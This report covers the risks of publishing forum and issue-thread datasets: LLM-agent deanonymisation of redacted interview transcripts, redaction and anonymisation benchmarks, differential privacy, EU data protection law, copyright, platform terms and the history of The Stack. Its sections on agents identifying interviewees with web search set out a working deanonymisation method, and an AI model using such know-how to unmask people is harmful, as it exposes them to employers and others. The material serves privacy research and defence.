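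An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues report that one version of their attack found about 9% of the people who had a match, and 90% of its matches were correct, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that result requires fewer than about one false match per million targets. They tested only 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to establish a rate that low, so the 9% figure deserves little weight.

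### The redacted interviews

The people in those experiments had identified themselves in advance. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published interviews that are a better guide to what happens after a real release. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some details before putting the transcripts online. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

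Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. The model rated its confidence as very high in seven cases. Li compared the methods, timelines and team make-up in those transcripts with the papers and accepted six matches. Some of the six were theses, which have a single author and so point to one person. A match to a paper with several authors narrows the interviewee down to a short list. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

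Lermen and colleagues used their own agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the team judged nine of these matches correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the profiles of the people named. The counts of six and nine both rest on the researchers' own judgement, since no interviewee has confirmed a match. The fractions also don't describe the whole dataset, since six and nine people are about 5% and 7% of the 125 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most participants seem to have stayed anonymous so far.

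That does little to reassure the 43 people. Li points out that some interviewees criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. The risk can also grow after the transcripts are released. A scientist who described an unpublished project becomes easier to identify once the paper on it appears, and by then other people have copies of the transcript.

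When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answer is fair if participants understood the redaction that way. But the interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and some may have taken that as a promise. People who post on forums have received no such warning or assurance, so a team that redacts their posts can't cite their consent if the redaction fails.

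### What automatic redaction catches

Some redaction tools use pattern matching to find strings with a predictable form, such as email addresses and access keys. Others use named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the words that refer to people, places or organisations. Newer tools instruct a large language model to remove personal details from the text.

A careful pipeline combines several methods and checks the result. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, runs five detectors over comments, quoted strings and the full commit history, and rewrites authors' names and email addresses. If a final check still finds a secret or a serious personal detail, the pipeline holds back the whole repository until someone investigates. It leaves function and variable names unchanged so that the code keeps working, so a person's name would remain in a function called `noors_workaround`.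 The final check can only catch what the detectors can recognise.

The best measurements for issue threads concern secrets. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 54,148 suspicious strings from GitHub issues, of which 5,881 were real passwords or keys. They trained their own detector on 75% of the strings, kept 15% for testing, and compared the detector with other tools.

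| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching alone | 6.8% | 100% |
| TruffleHog, a widely used secret scanner | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| StarPII, from the BigCode project | 93.1% | 85.5% |
| IssueGuard's own model | 92.5% | 92.9% |

Recall in the first row is perfect only because the benchmark consists of strings that the same patterns had already picked out. Secrets in unusual formats never entered the test, so the other recall figures may be too high as well. On 178 popular public repositories, the precision of IssueGuard's model fell to 51%, with recall at 87%. A team that relied on it there would delete about as many harmless strings as real secrets and still miss about one secret in eight.

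Even with scores like these, a tool can leave many identifiers in a large corpus. If a collection contains a million email addresses and the tool finds 90% of them, 100,000 remain. Raising recall to 99% still leaves 10,000. The tool is also more likely to miss at least one mention of a person whose name appears often. If a name appears five times and the tool has a 90% chance of catching it each time, it catches all five only 59% of the time. That figure assumes errors are independent, but real errors aren't, and a tool that misses an unusual name once may well miss it everywhere.

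A deeper problem with using recall to measure privacy is that it counts every detail equally. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that a tool can score well by deleting genders and large states while leaving exact dates of birth. They measured the chance of re-identification instead. They generated text simulating doctor's appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings, based on profiles drawn from American census data. They then ran 12 redaction tools over the text and had a language model guess what was missing. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to single them out with a probability above one in five.

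After redaction, the model re-identified an average of 44% of people when the text stated their details in standard form, and 69% when the details appeared in slang, odd formatting or partly masked. Microsoft's commercial Azure service, the best tool, lowered these rates to 22% and 33%, but it did so by deleting a good deal of harmless text. With Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that many dataset teams use, the rates were 41% and 77%. Technical discussion is full of paths, logs and configuration files, which can contain details in non-standard form, such as Noor's name in `/home/noor.visser/`.

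With easy details, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers, and it rose as the text contained more of them. In a smaller comparison, the re-identification rate after using Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while a tool built on GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages. The percentages don't transfer to forum posts, because Krčo and colleagues chose profiles that were easy to single out. The ranking of the tools and the effect of formatting are more likely to carry over.

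*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who knew three facts about a person and used them to find that person's record. In WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the attacker found the right record 97% of the time in the original text and 82% of the time after Azure had redacted it. In exam-style medical cases, 74% of the information was still available after redaction, compared with 85% on the same measure for unredacted text. Much of what survived was medical content that a useful dataset has to keep. These results show that redaction barely interferes with recognising someone, but the much-quoted 74% does not mean that 74% of patients are identifiable.

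*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that no specification can define what a program should remove from free text, because whether a detail is private depends on who is speaking, to whom and about what. On this view, redaction lowers the risk by an unknown amount, but no team can claim that it makes people's privacy safe. The later *RAT-Bench* and *A False Sense of Privacy* support this objection. It is too pessimistic about secrets and email addresses, which look much the same everywhere and whose removal prevents real harm, but it is right about statements like "I have surgery on Thursday", whose privacy depends on the context.

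### Rewriting the text

A language model can also rewrite a passage so that it reveals less, for instance by changing "a dental clinic in Harlingen" to "a small healthcare business". *Tau-Eval* (2025) found that language models were the most effective anonymisers it tested, but they made the text markedly less useful, to a degree that depended on the task. Rewritten film reviews still showed whether the reviewer liked the film, but performance fell sharply on tasks that depend on exact wording, such as medical inference and spotting fake news. Diagnosing a software fault from a log is probably closer to these tasks.

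Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared anonymization methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an agent had already identified the speaker or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They also introduced their own method, AURA, which uses a model with web search to find details that could identify a particular speaker, masks those passages, writes vaguer replacements and chooses the version that leaks least. Three different models then tried to identify the speakers again. The team measured usefulness by checking how many pairs, each made up of a fact about the speaker and something the speaker had said, could still be recovered.

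| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One short instruction to a language model | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| One detailed instruction on what to change and what to keep | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier method that rewrites in several rounds | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, adapted to each speaker | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
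| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

In most of the table, greater privacy comes with less usefulness. The detailed instruction protected people less than the short one, presumably because it also told the model what to preserve. AURA is an exception, since it beat the earlier method on both privacy and usefulness. It also worked about as well on models that a team can host itself, which avoids sending the posts to an outside company. However, the comparison is small, and Li and colleagues designed both the method and the test. AURA is also not guaranteed to protect against a stronger attacker.

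Wen and Li used newer models and a different kind of test. They built 822 invented interviews around the public details of real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so the right answer was always known. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. To test defences, the team used 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. After Presidio masked the named entities, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these. Average accuracy across all the models fell.

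| Treatment | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Named entities masked | 62.0% |
| Named entities masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages removed that a trained model judged identifying | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because phrases that combine details such as a job description, a project and a date contain few names to mask. Adding false details worked best, preventing every model from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right answer. A dataset with invented facts is also a poor basis for research unless those facts are irrelevant to the research question.

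Without web search, three of the models could still identify 15% to 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training. Taking the original posts offline would therefore not fully undo a release. The test deliberately used people with a public presence, so the figures would be lower for most forum users. AURA was not among the defences tested, so its effectiveness against these newer attackers is unknown.

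### Synthetic text

A team can train a model on real posts and publish new posts that the model generates, instead of altering the originals. Without further precautions, this protects people unevenly. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, synthetic medical cases still revealed 48% of the original information. A model can repeat text it memorised, so a convincing synthetic issue about a dental clinic may be a copy of Noor's.

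Differential privacy adds a mathematical limit. The idea is to inject enough randomness that the output would look nearly the same whether or not any one record had been in the data. Formally, for two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible outputs, a method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including Noor's issue can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 4 the factor is about 55. With ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although such a method may still protect privacy better in practice.

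*SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of producing synthetic text on nine medical, financial and legal datasets. The dataset most like a forum consists of social media posts about drug side effects. A classifier trained on the real posts scored 78.6 out of 100. One trained on the best synthetic posts scored 56.8 at ε = 4 and 42.2 at ε = 0.5, hardly more than the 41.8 it would get by always choosing the most common label. No method was best on every dataset, and some did worse than guessing.

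On court cases, *SynthTextEval* (2025) also found that differential privacy with ε = 8 reduced the leakage of personal details only slightly and made the text less useful. On WildChat, Xin and colleagues produced text at ε = 3 that a judging model rated 1.63 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.09 for the originals. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so more coherent text is probably possible now.

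*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports 32.68% accuracy on a task with texts from PubMed, a database of medical research, at the strict privacy setting of ε = 1, compared with 34.60% from training on the real texts. If this newer method does as well on messier material, a formal privacy guarantee now reduces accuracy much less than it used to. Support threads would be a hard test, because they are useful for rare details such as an exact error message, and differential privacy suppresses whatever appears in only one record.

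The guarantee also covers less than people tend to assume, because it protects a single record, which in a forum dataset is usually a post or a thread. Someone with five posts gets a bound of 5ε, so with ε = 1 per post, including that person's posts could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 148. Tomas never posted, but his name could appear in several colleagues' threads, and nobody would count those records as his. A team can set the limit per person instead, which requires more noise and a reliable list of who appears in which records.

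Public posts raise a further problem because the generator is normally a language model already trained on much of the web, and the guarantee doesn't cover what it learned there. Sun and colleagues found that datasets that overlapped more with web text tended to yield better synthetic copies, and that those copies also made it easier to tell whether a given record had been in the original. The overlap should be small for hospital notes, but Noor's issue has been on a public web page since the night she posted it. A generator trained on that page could reproduce her words without the team breaking any promise.

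## What do data protection law, licences and platform terms allow?

Removing names rarely makes a discussion anonymous, so a team that publishes one usually has to comply with data protection law. It also needs the right to copy the text and must follow the terms it accepted when it used the website. These permissions come from different parties. Project maintainers can license their code, but they can't waive a commenter's privacy. Even if the commenter agrees to publication, the team must still follow GitHub's rules.

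An invented Reddit thread provides a comparison with the unredacted version of Noor's issue. In the thread, three hobbyists discuss backup programs and say nothing about themselves. The team wrote to all three, and they agreed to publication under an open licence. The team then scraped the thread without asking Reddit.

| Permission | Noor's GitHub issue | The Reddit thread |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Probably a breach: health details, a colleague's address, and no notice to either person | Probably fine: the authors agreed, and the text reveals little about them |
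| Copyright | Probably fine, if the project's open licence extends to issues | Fine: the authors own their posts and licensed them |
| Platform terms | Doubtful: GitHub lets researchers use public information that is not personal | A breach: Reddit forbids scraping without its permission |

If the hobbyists had emailed their own posts to the team, there would be no breach, even though the published text would be the same.

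### When a post is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone is identifiable if others could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Posting under a username doesn't take a person outside this definition, and the GDPR has no general exception for public information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, lists discussion forums among the usual targets of scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and treats indirectly identifying details as personal data. Better technology makes more people identifiable under this test, so cheap AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested bring many more posts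 within the definition.

The GDPR applies to any team established in the EU. It applies to teams elsewhere mainly if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor those people's behaviour there. Downloading old threads once may not count as monitoring, but following the same accounts for years is much more likely to.

A dispute that followed the collapse of Banco Popular in 2017 concerned whether coded data remain personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would see their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which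 oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice decided that comments submitted to the Single Resolution Board (SRB) related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). That reasoning applies readily to bug reports and code reviews. The court also held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. Coded comments may be personal data for the SRB, which has the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the commenters. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because the court judged that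 duty from the SRB's position at the time of collection. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its reasoning carries over to the GDPR, which defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

Lawyers differ on how much freedom the EU court's ruling on pseudonymised data gives. Skadden's *In a Landmark Decision, EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not* (2025) welcomes the ruling as more practical than the regulators' earlier approach and expects it to allow new uses of data. DeBandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of 'personal data'* puts more weight on the duty to inform people, which still applies. The regulators have since moved towards the court's position. In its account of the EDPB's July 2026 guidelines on anonymisation, the Maltese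 authority IDPC notes that whether data counts as anonymous can vary from one organisation to another.

The ruling probably gives less freedom for forum text than Skadden hopes, because forum posts can be searched for online, whereas Deloitte had no public copy of the shareholders' comments to search. If a team lets one auditor read coded posts on a computer without internet access, under a contract that forbids identification, the auditor may well hold no personal data. But if the team puts the same file online, anyone can paste Noor's sentence about the dental clinic into a search engine.

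### Finding a legal basis

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and needs one of six legal bases, such as consent. Public universities can often rely on a task in the public interest, if national law gives them one, and private organisations that scrape for AI training often rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB sets three conditions for relying on legitimate interest: the interest must be legitimate, the personal data must be necessary to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

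Studying how people diagnose software faults is a legitimate interest, but it doesn't require disclosing Noor's surgery or Tomas Dekker's email address. The unredacted release therefore fails the necessity test, and there is no need to weigh interests. A redacted version is more likely to pass. Publishing the data also needs its own justification, even if the team already has one for analysing it, because publication exposes the data to an unlimited number of people. The GDPR requires controllers to set up their systems so that this doesn't happen by default without the person's involvement.

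Noor's sentence about her surgery also contains health data. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data, along with data on subjects such as religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". Noor posted the sentence herself and presumably knew the page was public, so a team can reasonably argue that this exception applies. But regulators read it narrowly, and it would not apply if rowanb had mentioned an illness Tomas had. Another exception covers research, but it depends on EU or national law, so it varies between countries. The EDPB thinks an earlier court ruling on search engines may help controllers whose scrapers pick up sensitive details by accident, provided they take measures to prevent the collection and spread of such details. It wants controllers to check this case by case.

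### What the research provisions relax

The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, and lets researchers store the data for longer. They do not have to notify each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They can also refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. They still need a legal basis for processing the data, and must take safeguards such as collecting no more than they need and using pseudonyms where these suffice for the research.

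Who counts as a researcher therefore matters, and the EDPB (2026) issued guidelines on this in April 2026. *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes them as covering academic, public-sector and commercial research, including research that uses AI and large datasets. Six factors help to decide whether a project qualifies. The guidelines were open for consultation until 25 June 2026. In a joint opinion on the proposed reforms, the EDPB and the EDPS also asked for a definition that requires a systematic method, independence and verifiable results, according to Stevens & Bolton. A company laboratory could meet such a definition, but it would struggle to if it labelled product development as research and published nothing.

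### Notice and erasure after publication

A team that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally tell that person within a month. For a dataset with as many participants as Rahman and colleagues', a university could plausibly argue that telling everyone would take disproportionate effort. It would then have to protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have sent them, for example on a web page about the dataset. The EDPB warns that controllers who are not doing research, archiving or statistics should not routinely use this exception.

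Suppose Noor finds her thread in the dataset and asks the team to delete it. If the team relies on legitimate interest, she can object, and the team must show compelling grounds to keep processing it. The research exemption seems unlikely to justify a refusal, because losing one thread out of millions would barely impair the research. The team would have a stronger case for the exemption with a small annotated collection, where each deletion changes the published results.

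Deleting the thread from the team's server leaves other people's copies in place. The GDPR requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the erasure request. The team can do this if it knows who downloaded the file. If downloads were anonymous, it can post a notice, but the downloaders may not see it. Each company that trains on the file is also, in principle, a separate controller with its own duties. The EDPB says the original scraper is generally not responsible for what those companies do with the file, so Noor may have to find them and ask each one to delete the thread.

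### Regulators' advice on scraping

The EDPB's scraping guidelines cover private organisations but not public universities, and they don't address those who scrape data only to hold datasets for others, without intending to train a model. The GDPR still applies to both groups, so a university that publishes a forum corpus has to work out by analogy what regulators expect. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) stresses that the guidelines apply to organisations that reuse ready-made datasets. A company that downloads the university's corpus therefore has more direct guidance than the university that made it.

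Much of the advice is still useful to a publisher. The EDPB recommends setting precise criteria before collection, excluding sites that structurally contain certain kinds of data or clearly oppose scraping, and then filtering the text and pseudonymising or anonymising it. It also suggests recording the collection date so that others can judge the data's accuracy. A site's objection to scraping starts as a matter of platform policy, but it can therefore also count against a team under data protection law.

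Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB's draft for acknowledging that controllers may not know what they have collected and that a trained model can't easily unlearn it, but says the requirements don't always account for these limits. The criticism is fair for a crawl of the open web but weaker for a team that collects threads from a few named sites, since the team can inspect a sample to find out what kinds of personal details the threads contain. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

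### The Digital Omnibus

The rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the package would have established that data are not necessarily personal even if they could be used to identify someone. Member states rejected this change, and the position they agreed in October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Earlier in the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2026) had added a paragraph on what happens when someone passes pseudonymised data on or makes them available, which is the issue a public corpus raises.

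Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the same position would allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, even if the data isn't pseudonymised, while people keep a right to object. The Austrian privacy group noyb considers this a disaster. According to its October 2026 statement, *AI*, the text assumes that a company's interest prevails, and the safeguards it mentions would apply anyway. Developers can already rely on legitimate interest if they meet the EDPB's three conditions, so the dispute is over whether they would still have to show that people's rights don't outweigh their own interests.

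None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its position before negotiations with member states can begin, and Rudl expected that in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that the Parliament's talks had paused after a split in its largest political group. Even if the AI provision passes, it's unclear whether publishing a corpus for unknown others to train on would count as training.

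### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Federal rules on research with human subjects mainly protect identifiable private information, so an ethics board can often treat public posts as exempt. California's privacy law applies to larger businesses and generally not to nonprofit universities, and it excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves. An American university could therefore publish Noor's issue without breaking any American privacy statute. A Dutch university that did the same would probably breach the GDPR, and a European company that downloaded the issue from the American university would still have to comply with it.

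### Copying for analysis and copying for others

Copyright protects the wording of a post if it is original enough. "Restores fail since the upgrade" probably isn't, but a reviewer's three-paragraph explanation of why a design is wrong almost certainly is. The EU's highest court held in 2009 that even an extract of 11 words can qualify. A team collecting thousands of threads must therefore assume that many contain copyrighted text.

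EU law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, if they have lawful access to the works. They may keep the copies securely, including to verify their results. A separate exception allows anyone to mine text unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice. Both exceptions cover copying and extracting data, but neither gives a general right to put the copies online, which copyright law treats as a separate act that needs its own permission.

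The distinction exists because an analysis doesn't compete with the original. If a researcher publishes a count of how often reviewers apologise, readers who want the reviews still have to visit the site, but a published copy of the reviews can replace the site. Under British law, researchers may copy works for non-commercial text analysis, but they infringe copyright if they transfer the copy to someone else without the owner's authorisation. German law lets researchers share their copies with a defined group working on the same project and with individuals who check the quality of the work, but not with the public.

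The German case about LAION, a nonprofit that compiled a large dataset for image models, shows how a team can use this distinction. A photographer sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check whether it matched its description. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in 2024 that the research exception covered the download, and an appeal court upheld the outcome in December 2025. LAION had published links and descriptions, not the pictures.

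In the United States the same questions fall under fair use, a flexible exception that courts apply case by case. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books for a search engine that displayed only short snippets. That ruling helps a team that analyses threads more than one that distributes them in full. People pay for books, but few would have paid to read forum posts, so a court might find that releasing them does little harm to any market. A team would need a lawyer's advice before planning a release around that argument.

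### Openly licensed discussions

A licence that permits redistribution avoids the problem. Stack Exchange users license their posts under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, in version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 depending on when they posted. Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the posts, even for profit, as long as they credit the author, link to the licence and indicate changes. Anyone who publishes an adapted version, such as a translation, must use the same or a compatible licence, and nobody may add terms that restrict what the licence allows.

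These conditions can make it harder to protect people. A team that gives access only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass the posts on would be adding a restriction that the licence rules out. Replacing usernames with codes removes the required credit. A link to the original question can supply it, but also leads readers to the username. Version 4.0 lets authors ask others to remove their names where practicable, but this helps a team only if the authors make that request.

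Lawyers also disagree about whether the share-alike condition extends to a model trained on the posts. If the model counts as an adaptation, its developer may have to license it on the same terms. If training is fair use or falls under an exception for text mining, the developer doesn't need the licence and isn't bound by its conditions. The licence clearly does apply to a published copy of the posts.

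The Common Pile v0.1, by Kandpal and colleagues, is the largest attempt to build a training corpus that includes discussions and uses only public-domain or openly licensed text. It contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This rules out licences that prohibit commercial use or changes. Stack Exchange qualified, as did the Ubuntu chat logs, which their publisher had released into the public domain. Two models with 7 billion parameters, trained on the collection, performed about as well as comparable models from 2023 trained on unlicensed text.

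For GitHub, Kandpal and colleagues relied on the site's terms of service, under which anyone who adds content to a repository with a licence notice licenses that content under the same licence. They read this as including issues, pull requests and comments. Their reading is sensible, but a court could disagree, because an issue sits beside the repository's files and Noor may not have thought she was adding anything to the project. The collection's GitHub threads would then lose their clearest permission. In repositories without a licence, GitHub's terms give other users little more than the right to view and copy content within GitHub.

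Licence labels can also be wrong. People sometimes upload text they don't own and attach an open licence to it, which is called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues excluded sources whose labels they considered unreliable and recorded a licence for each document, but no team can check where every pasted error message came from.

An accurate licence label doesn't resolve privacy issues. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licence explicitly doesn't license privacy rights, and software licences such as MIT contain no terms about them. Even if rowanb licensed the remark about Tomas's mistake with the permissions, a team would still need a legal basis to publish it in Europe.

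### What the platforms permit

A platform's terms bind the people who accept them, regardless of who owns the posts. The table lists the main rules that the four companies had published by late 2025. The companies revise these rules often, so a team should save a dated copy of the version in force when it collects the data.

| Platform | Research use | Redistribution | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
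| GitHub | Allowed for public, non-personal information if the resulting publications are open access | Depends on the repository's licence; the terms prohibit selling personal information and using it for spam | No separate ban for outsiders; licences and the rules on personal information apply |
| Reddit | Non-commercial research with Reddit's approval | No general right to publish copies; developers must delete posts that users delete | Requires express permission |
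| Stack Exchange | Allowed under the Creative Commons licence | Allowed with credit and under the same licence | Downloaders of the official data files must state that they are not for training language models |
| Discord | No scraping without written consent; programs that use its API may take only what their stated function needs | No general right to publish messages | No training on messages from the API without permission |

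A team that treats Noor's issue as public may easily overlook the word "non-personal" in GitHub's policy, which doesn't extend to the personal details in the issue. The open access requirement applies to the paper and doesn't oblige anyone to publish the data.

The statement about language models that Stack Exchange has downloaders make is hard to reconcile with a licence that permits any use. The sanction is mild, since the company reserves the right to refuse future downloads to someone who distributes a file for training. A person who gets the same posts from an older archive never made the statement, and the licence still permits training. Discord has no such alternative, because members don't put their messages under an open licence when they post.

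Reddit's deletion rule would be hard to reconcile with a static dataset release, even if Reddit had approved the research. A team can remove deleted posts from its own copy every week, but it can't remove them from copies that others have already downloaded.

Platform terms don't always override copyright exceptions. EU law makes contract terms unenforceable where they stop a research organisation from using the exception for text mining. A European university could therefore argue that Reddit's terms can't prohibit its analysis. Reddit could reply that the exception requires lawful access and that scraping against its rules doesn't qualify, a question that remains unsettled. Even if the university were right, the exception wouldn't allow it to publish the threads.

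### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has licensed its content to companies such as Google, and since 2025 it has sued others that took it without paying. It sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging breach of its user agreement and related wrongs. Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson rejected that attempt for all five claims in September 2026. She found that the user agreement bound Anthropic, and cited an allegation that the company's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times. Her ruling concerns which court hears the dispute and leaves open whether Anthropic owes Reddit anything.

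The decision does favour the view that platforms can enforce their terms independently of copyright. In 2024 another judge in the same federal district dismissed the social network X's case against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was using contract law to control posts that belonged to its users. The two decisions answer different procedural questions, but they support different views, and a higher court may have to choose between them.

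Reddit's other case goes further, because the defendants may never have accessed its website. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, which sells search results, took Reddit posts from Google's result pages, and that the AI search company Perplexity used them. Reddit is suing under an American law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. A federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case in the summer of 2026, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) report. The case was still under way in November, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

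Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. The article is mainly about a similar suit by Google against SerpApi, which a judge dismissed in July 2026 while allowing Google to try again. With the courts this divided, a team can't assume it is safe to take Reddit posts from a search engine or somebody else's archive. Reddit has so far pursued companies, and a small academic study is a much less attractive target. But a university that published millions of threads would be giving away what Reddit sells, so redistribution is riskier than analysis here as well.

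### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. This requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers can ask these platforms directly for public data. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply through a national regulator for data that are not public, such as internal figures on how a recommendation system ranks posts. The regulator vets applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

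In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching these duties by obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers little help to someone who wants to publish developer discussions. Vetted researchers can request data only from platforms the Commission has designated, which by the end of 2025 did not include GitHub, Reddit, Stack Exchange or Discord. Their research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, minors and fundamental rights. A study of harassment on a designated platform could qualify, but collecting text to train a coding model could not. Researchers must make their results available free of charge but keep the underlying data confidential.

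## What happened to datasets that were released in full?

Three of the datasets released in full for anyone to download had very different outcomes. The Stack, a collection of source code, has grown over three versions, and people can still ask to have their code removed. The download link for Discord Unveiled, a collection of chat messages, was removed after the press reported on it. A set of a million posts from the social network Bluesky was online for less than a day.

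### How The Stack grew

BigCode began in 2022 as a joint project of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the software company ServiceNow. Its goal was to train an open model for writing code and to show what went into it, which few developers of such models did. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, ServiceNow's researchers downloaded repositories listed in GH Archive, dropped large and duplicate files, and kept code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. The first release, in October 2022, had about 3 TB of code in 30 programming languages. By December, the dataset had grown to 6.4 TB in 358 languages.

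The project's stewards kept the unfiltered original, which they may need to trace where a piece of code came from. The dataset card lists its size as 102 TB in one passage and 92 TB in another. To get the 6.4 TB release, people had to agree to follow each file's original licence, move to the newest usable version whenever BigCode released one, and impose the same terms on anyone who got a copy from them. The card lists 50,200 downloads by 3 May 2023.

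In March 2023 BigCode added 54 GB of GitHub issues to its collection of source files, because conversation might help to train coding assistants. The issues are less than 1% of the collection by size, but people probably say much more about themselves and each other in issues than in source files. BigCode applied the same opt-out to both.

BigCode also needed a way to find personal details in code, and neither pattern matching nor commercial products did this well enough. It had people mark up 12,000 samples from The Stack and used them to train StarPII, the detector that Rahman and colleagues later tested on issue threads. StarPII looks for names, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords, and its model card gives an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so a tool with 90% precision and 90% recall has the same score as one with 99% precision and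 82.5% recall, even though the second misses nearly twice as many details.

To build the detector, BigCode had to show the private details to more people. It paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries a total of $39,000 to read the samples and mark what was private. Their annotations show exactly where the names and passwords are, so BigCode releases them only to researchers it approves case by case. The precaution is sensible even though anyone could download the code the samples came from, because the annotations would save them the effort of searching through 6.4 TB.

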